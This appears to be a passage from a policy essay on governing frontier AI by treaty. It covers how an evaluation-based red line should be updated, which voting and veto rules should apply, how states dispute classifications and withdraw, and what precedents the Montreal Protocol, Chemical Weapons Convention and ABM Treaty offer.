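None of the procedures described so far distinguishes between tightening a rule and loosening it. The Montreal Protocol uses the same vote to raise an allowance as to cut one, and the chemical convention uses the same route to take a chemical off a list as to put it on. There is a case for treating the two differently when the rule is a red line. Wrongly loosening the test could lead to a catastrophe that no later vote can undo, whereas wrongly tightening it would lose some companies money and deprive the public of some useful models.

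The emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft would mostly be used to tighten limits. It applies only where "inaction poses a security risk", which is much more often true when a limit is too loose than when it is too tight.

There are also arguments for the opposite approach. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied how states might update rules built into AI chips, and considered a "ratchet" under which the rules could only become more permissive. This could make states more willing to join, because they wouldn't have to fear harsher rules later. But, as Aarne and Petrie point out, states also couldn't start with loose rules and add restrictions once evidence of danger appeared. They think a ratchet might suit a treaty that starts out very strict, perhaps after a serious accident. A treaty that sets a capability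 threshold most current models pass would instead start out loose.

Favouring tightening also has practical difficulties. A single revision can both tighten and loosen a protocol, as METR's January 2026 revision would have done with limits of 100 minutes and five minutes. A panel could also combine a stricter hacking test with a more lenient biology test and call the package a tightening. Any rule based on direction would therefore have to apply to each threshold separately, judging the direction by which verdicts change near that threshold.

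Another danger is that mistakes become permanent. Suppose two-thirds of forty states can raise the assumed attacker's budget, which makes the test stricter, but all forty must agree to lower it. The conference raises the budget to $500, and a year later police records show that real attackers never spend more than $80. One state whose companies pass the stricter test could then keep everyone else's models illegal. A veto would be even harder to justify for error corrections. If a faulty checker had been accepting wrong answers, some banned models would be below the red line, but any rival government could stop them from being cleared.

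A reasonable compromise is to ignore direction in the first two rows of the table, where the question is whether the test measures correctly. In the third row, where states are making a choice, assuming a stronger attacker could require two-thirds and assuming a weaker one three-quarters. A budget increase could also expire after two years unless two-thirds renewed it. Aarne and Petrie suggest something like this for chip rules, which would last perhaps three months at a time. A distracted conference could let a necessary restriction lapse, but expiry would force states to look at the evidence again.

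The full procedure protects the threshold against both loosening and tightening. But a test that nobody updates becomes looser without a vote. If attackers go from using one million tokens per attempt to ten million and the annex stays the same, the treaty permits more dangerous hacking than it did when it was signed. A procedure that makes every change difficult therefore favours those who gain from an outdated test.

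### The cost of a veto

Requiring unanimity for a stronger test gives each state a veto over the official recognition of a danger. Aarne and Petrie observed that when every approver must agree, the most risk-tolerant one largely sets the risk tolerance of the whole system, and that a larger group of approvers will usually contain somebody more tolerant. A simple calculation shows how quickly this grows. Suppose a stronger test is fully justified, and each of forty states has a 5% chance of blocking it anyway, because of lobbying, an election or an unrelated quarrel. If the states decide independently, the chance that nobody blocks it is

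0.95^40 ≈ 13%

Under a two-thirds rule, the same proposal would almost certainly pass, because blocking it would take 14 refusals. Real governments don't decide independently, and allies voting together would make unanimity somewhat easier than this. But a state whose leading company faces a ban probably has a much higher than 5% chance of objecting.

The case for the veto is that majorities can abuse their power. Aarne and Petrie give the example of rules that throttle a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. A majority could do the same more subtly through a testing protocol, by adopting a scaffold that suits the target country's models or by raising the assumed attacker's budget just enough that a rival's best model fails. Each change could have a respectable scientific reason. A government outvoted in this way might fairly object that a treaty it ratified to control dangerous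 AI was being used against its own industry.

Letting an objecting state keep the old test for its own models would work badly for AI, even though it would avoid both problems in theory. The state with the strongest reason to opt out would usually be the one with the dangerous model, and a copy of that model could cause harm anywhere. An opt-out makes more sense for reporting rules or laboratory procedures, where one state's refusal doesn't endanger the others.

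The strength of a state's objection that it did not consent to a change depends on what it knew when it joined. A state that ratified the Montreal Protocol could read that two-thirds of the parties might change its limits, so a later adjustment used a power the state had granted. A treaty that lets a panel "update Annex A from time to time" gives much less warning that the panel might redefine the attacker. The consent of every state is therefore most valuable at the beginning, when they can all agree on which powers to delegate and how to limit them. After that, a state that loses a vote within those limits has been outvoted under rules it accepted. It can still withdraw, but that is a weak safeguard if, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, it would have to give up most of its AI chips.

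The United States and China would probably demand a veto over changes in the third row, whatever other states preferred. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a blocking vote in any such system. Giving a veto to two states does less damage than giving it to forty. If each had the same 5% chance of obstructing a justified stronger test, the test would get past both about 90% of the time. The other 38 states would have to accept a veto they didn't share, though a double majority like the one in the Montreal Protocol could make that easier to accept. A budget increase could require a majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of those that don't, so that neither group could redefine the attacker without the other.

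## What happens when states disagree about the classification

States can still disagree about which category a change belongs in, even when the categories are set in advance. Suppose the panel in the sample treaty wants to raise the token budget from one million to ten million. Of the forty member states, 22 support the change, eight oppose it and ten take no position. If the change counts as better elicitation within the agreed conditions, it takes effect, because blocking it requires objections from 14 states. If it counts as a different misuser or budget, it fails, because it needs 27 votes. The states' positions are the same either way, so whoever picks the category decides whether the company's model becomes illegal.

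### How the Chemical Weapons Convention decides

Under paragraph 5 of *Article XV*, a state that wants to change an annex by the simplified route sends its proposal to the Director-General, who heads the convention's secretariat. The Director-General forwards the proposal to every member and must evaluate all its possible consequences for the convention within 60 days. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has up to 90 days to examine the proposal, including whether it is technical enough for this route, and to recommend adoption or rejection.

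The recommendation becomes final unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the Conference of all members decides at its next session whether the proposal qualifies as technical and whether to adopt it. The convention treats this decision as a "matter of substance", which requires consensus if possible and otherwise two-thirds of the states present and voting. A single state can therefore send the proposal to the Conference for debate, but it can't block the change on its own.

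The nerve agent proposal that followed the Salisbury attack went through every step:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submit the proposal |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General circulates an evaluation |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption |
| April 2019 | Russia objects, days before the 90-day period ends |
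| 27 November 2019 | The Conference rules that the proposal qualifies, then adopts it |
| June 2020 | The change takes effect |

Russia's foreign ministry called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view", according to Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (2019). Russia would have had a weak case for disputing the classification, because the convention applies its simplified procedure to every change to the list of chemicals. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the Conference still made a separate finding on the classification.

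Russia's objection gave it bargaining leverage. In February 2019 the Executive Council had rejected Russia's own list of five chemical families because the secretariat doubted that one of them met the guidelines, according to Sanders-Zakre's *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (2019). Burundi objected to that rejection, as CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) reported, so both proposals reached the Conference. Russia asked members to treat them as a package and submitted a modified version of its own proposal in September. It dropped its objection after the other states accepted that version, according to Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

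This procedure has two weaknesses for an AI treaty. The first is that the states that want a change also judge whether it is technical. A single negative vote defeats a full amendment, but two-thirds of the Conference can call the same change technical and adopt it. The second is that a majority can avoid the question by denying that it is changing anything. In June 2018 the members voted, over strong opposition, to let the convention's organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. According to the CWC Coalition, Nigeria later suggested that the members should have used the amendment procedure, and Western states replied that the existing text already allowed the decision.

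The procedure is also slow. The Conference adopted the nerve agent proposal 407 days after its sponsors submitted it. At the rate METR measured in January 2026, the leading models' time horizons would grow almost ninefold in that time.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dispute

In the 1990s, a dispute over classification, mostly within Washington, helped stop an update to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The 1972 treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only very limited defences against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. It did not limit theatre defences, which shoot down shorter-range missiles such as the Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991. But it barred both countries from giving theatre defences the ability to counter "strategic" missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode", and it did not define either term.

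The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains why this became a problem. In 1972 the two sides counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, so a defence against it might have broken the treaty. In late 1993 the Clinton administration began talks with Russia to find a dividing line.

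The United States proposed that a defence should fall under the treaty only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia wanted the line at 3 kilometres per second and argued that a system could have an ability that nobody had tested. Much the same disagreement arises over whether to use a score clause or an ability clause.

The agreements of September 1997 mostly followed the American approach. Some arms control analysts objected that an interceptor tested against targets at 5 kilometres per second would also work fairly well against strategic missiles, which reach at least 7. The interceptor would become gradually less effective against faster targets rather than stop working above the tested speed.

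The administration's lawyers and the Senate then had to settle whether the agreements changed the treaty. In 1994 Congress had passed a law under which no agreement that would "substantively modify" the ABM Treaty could bind the United States unless the president used the treaty-making procedure, which requires two-thirds of the Senate. The law didn't define "substantively". Legislators acknowledged in the accompanying report that opinions on its meaning varied widely, and told the administration to consult the Senate. The administration took a different position on each part of the package:

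| 1997 document | Content | Administration's position on Senate consent |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum on succession | Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan take the Soviet Union's place | Unnecessary, because the treaty's limits stay the same. Agreed to submit it in May 1997, under pressure |
| Statement on slower interceptors (up to 3 km per second) | Legal if test targets stay within 5 km per second and a range of 3,500 km | A "clarification" in 1993. By 1996 a substantive change, but one that Congress had arguably approved already. Agreed to submit it in March 1997 |
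| Statement on faster interceptors | Same limits on test targets, no interceptors in space, and each country judges whether its systems otherwise comply | A "clarification" in 1993. Agreed to submit it in March 1997 |
| Agreement on confidence-building | Notice of tests and yearly exchanges of data | Promised to the Senate with the rest |

The claim that Congress had already approved the dividing line rested on a defence law for 1996, which used the same speed and range to define which tests would bring a system under the treaty. The Justice Department had also advised, in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), that ordinary majorities in both houses could authorise the president to change a treaty substantially. Many members of Congress replied that the speed and range were only part of the deal, and they wanted to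 vote on all of it.

The administration argued that succession hadn't changed the limits, because the four new parties would share the single defensive site that the Soviet Union had been allowed. Senator John Warner, who had introduced the 1994 provision, answered in Congressional Record's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997) that the United States would lose its right to amend the treaty with just one partner. The treaty's commission worked by consensus, so any of the three smaller states could block an amendment that Russia had accepted. Warner had the better argument, because the memorandum changed who had to agree to alter the limits on missile defences, even though it left the limits themselves alone.

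The Senate won by attaching its demand to another treaty. The administration needed the Senate to approve changes to an agreement on conventional forces in Europe by 15 May 1997. Senators added the condition that the president first promise to submit the succession memorandum. The administration objected that the two matters were unrelated, but it didn't have the votes to remove the condition. Some senators wanted to use the debate to attack the whole ABM Treaty, while others supported the treaty and wanted to protect the Senate's role.

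That debate never took place. President Clinton had said he would submit the package once Russia's parliament approved a separate nuclear arms treaty. Parliament approved it in April 2000, but he never submitted the package. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), his successor's administration considered the ABM Treaty out of date and announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw. The withdrawal took effect six months later. Classifying the documents as amendments had given the treaty's critics a chance to block them.

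The treaty on conventional forces also provides a useful category between a technical update and an amendment. In May 1997, the Senate approved changes that redrew a map showing where certain limits on troops and equipment applied. The map wasn't formally part of the treaty, so redrawing it was not an amendment. But the White House conceded in a letter to the Senate's majority leader, printed in the Congressional Record (1997), that senators had consented on the basis of the original map. Redrawing it changed a "shared understanding", which required new approval from the Senate or Congress under a condition the Senate had adopted in 1988.

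A parliament could protect itself in the same way when it approves the sample treaty. It could record that it understands Annex A to allow one million tokens per task, and require the government to return to parliament before accepting a larger budget. This would bind only its own government, but if forty parliaments did the same, the simplified route for updating the annex would no longer work in practice.

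### Valid abroad, without force at home

An update can be valid under the treaty and still have no effect on the companies it was written for. A treaty creates obligations between governments, but courts and regulators apply national law, which doesn't always incorporate later changes to the treaty.

The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries had to stop producing by 2005 under the Montreal Protocol. The protocol allowed exceptions for "critical uses" that its parties agreed on. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced. They also decided that countries should permit new production only where existing stocks fell short. EPA permitted all 7,659 tonnes of new production, although American stocks were apparently at least as large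 as the entire allowance. The Council, an environmental group, sued EPA for ignoring the parties' decisions.

The court ruled for EPA. Judge Randolph held that the decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". He gave the example of a Senate-ratified treaty to save fuel, under which diplomats later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody would say that their agreement had changed American law. If such decisions did count as law, Congress might have given its lawmaking power to an international meeting, possibly in violation of the Constitution. The court avoided that question by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating with each other.

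The category of the decision also mattered in this case. The statute defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", which are binding changes that need no ratification. Both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments. So if the same states adopt two measures at one meeting, only the one labelled an adjustment becomes part of the protocol as American law defines it. But for methyl bromide, Congress told EPA to follow the schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and go no further, so EPA could not have relied on that instruction to enforce a stricter schedule adopted later, even by adjustment.

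Suppose the company's country joined the sample treaty and passed a law banning models that exceed 180 minutes under the original Annex A. After the revision took effect internationally, the company could still legally sell its 210-minute model at home. But the country's government would be in breach, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention a state can't use its own law as an excuse for not performing a treaty.

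A law that refers to Annex A "as updated" would avoid this, but in the United States it might face the constitutional objection the court described. It would be safer for parliament to authorize a national regulator to adopt each new version, though adoption takes time. The US Commerce Department published its rule on the new nerve agents in January 2021 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021)), about seven months after the international change took effect. An AI treaty should therefore set a deadline for national regulators as well as for its own updates.

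### What an objecting state can do

A government that disputes a revision needs some remedy, or it may simply ignore the result. The possible remedies affect the shared red line in different ways:

| Remedy | Company's model (210 minutes on the new test) | Shared red line |
|---|---|---|
| Objection that blocks the revision | Stays legal | The same for everyone, but with an outdated test |
| Objection that sends the revision to a vote | Stays legal until the vote | The same for everyone, after a delay |
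| Opting out | Stays legal under its own government | Splits in two |
| Provisional application | Illegal at once, perhaps legal again later | The same for everyone, but may move twice |
| Referral to an independent panel | Depends on the interim rule | The same for everyone, if states obey the ruling |
| Withdrawal | Free of the treaty after a notice period | No longer covers that state |

Opting out does more damage than any other remedy that keeps a state in the treaty. Companies in the other member states would have to compete with companies that face an easier test, and some of those states would soon want to opt out too. A state might reasonably get a few extra months to adapt its laws, if the exemption expires automatically.

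Provisional application means using the new test before the dispute is over. It stops a government from objecting just to gain time, but a company may lose months of sales to a revision that the parties later reject. A sensible interim rule would let the company keep selling access to its model but forbid it to publish the weights, because publication, unlike a pause in sales, can't be reversed.

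Referral works best for the narrow question of whether a revision falls within the power that states delegated. Three arbitrators who had no part in writing the revision could answer it from the treaty text and the negotiating record, without judging which test is scientifically better. This would avoid the chemical convention's problem of a majority judging its own proposal. States would have to accept the arbitrators' authority in advance, as with the EU's courts, and the United States and China may refuse to give outsiders that power. The treaty would then need a default rule. Sending disputed revisions to a two-thirds vote would be better than requiring every state's consent, which would let any state block a revision by inventing a dispute.

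Withdrawal is a state's last resort, but the threat of it affects every earlier step. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states be able to leave such an agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest a frontier data centre has been built to date is around four months, and members would need time to respond if a non-member started building one. The notice period suits a race with a non-member, but it would also let a member that dislikes a new test leave quickly.

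Other states may also dispute the withdrawal itself. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as legitimate. If the AI treaty had no withdrawal clause, a government might claim that a fundamental change of circumstances had released it. But under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and they clearly foresaw that somebody would update Annex A.

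### One disputed revision, from notice to decision

Suppose the sample treaty has forty member states, uses the four categories of change, and provides arbitrators for disputes about them. Any single state can challenge a classification. The panel proposes its full revision of Annex A, with a notes file, web search and ten million tokens, and classifies all of it as better elicitation.

| Day | Step |
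|---|---|
| 0 | The panel sends every state the new text and its bridging study |
| 30 | The secretariat publishes an evaluation of the consequences |
| 80 | The company's government challenges the classification of the token budget |
| 90 | The new tools take effect, and the budget goes to the arbitrators |
| 120 | The arbitrators rule on the classification |
| 150 | The conference votes on the budget |
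| 240 | The new budget takes effect |

The bridging study shows the government which part of the revision to challenge. With the new tools alone, the company's model rises from 150 minutes to 160, and no model's verdict changes. The larger budget raises it to 210 and puts two other companies' models over the line as well. The government has no reason to contest the notes file or the search engine, so it challenges only the budget. While the dispute lasts, all three companies may keep selling access to their models but may not publish the weights.

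The government argues to the arbitrators that the first version of Annex A shows which attacker the states had in mind, one who spent $5 per attempt. The revised test assumes $50. The panel replies that almost any criminal can afford $50, and that the states knew the annex would change. The arbitrators side with the government. The panel has given a good reason to prefer the larger budget, but it is up to the states to choose which attackers to guard against.

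The budget therefore needs 27 votes, and its supporters have 22. They offer to let the change expire after two years unless two-thirds of the states renew it, and six undecided governments join them. The revision passes with 28 votes. The company's government votes against it but is bound by it and has 90 days to get its regulator to adopt the new annex. If the arbitrators had accepted the panel's label, eight objections would have been too few to stop the larger budget, which would have taken effect with no expiry date. If they had ruled that the larger budget changed the threshold, one state's refusal would have defeated it.

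Even this faster procedure takes 150 days to reach a vote, long enough for the leading models' time horizons to double at METR's January rate. The government could still leave the treaty with four months' notice. If it gave notice on the day of the vote, it would be out on day 270, after only 30 days under the new test. If it gave notice on day 90, when the budget went to the arbitrators, it would be out before the new budget applied. The notice period should therefore be longer than the whole dispute procedure, including the time states get to comply.
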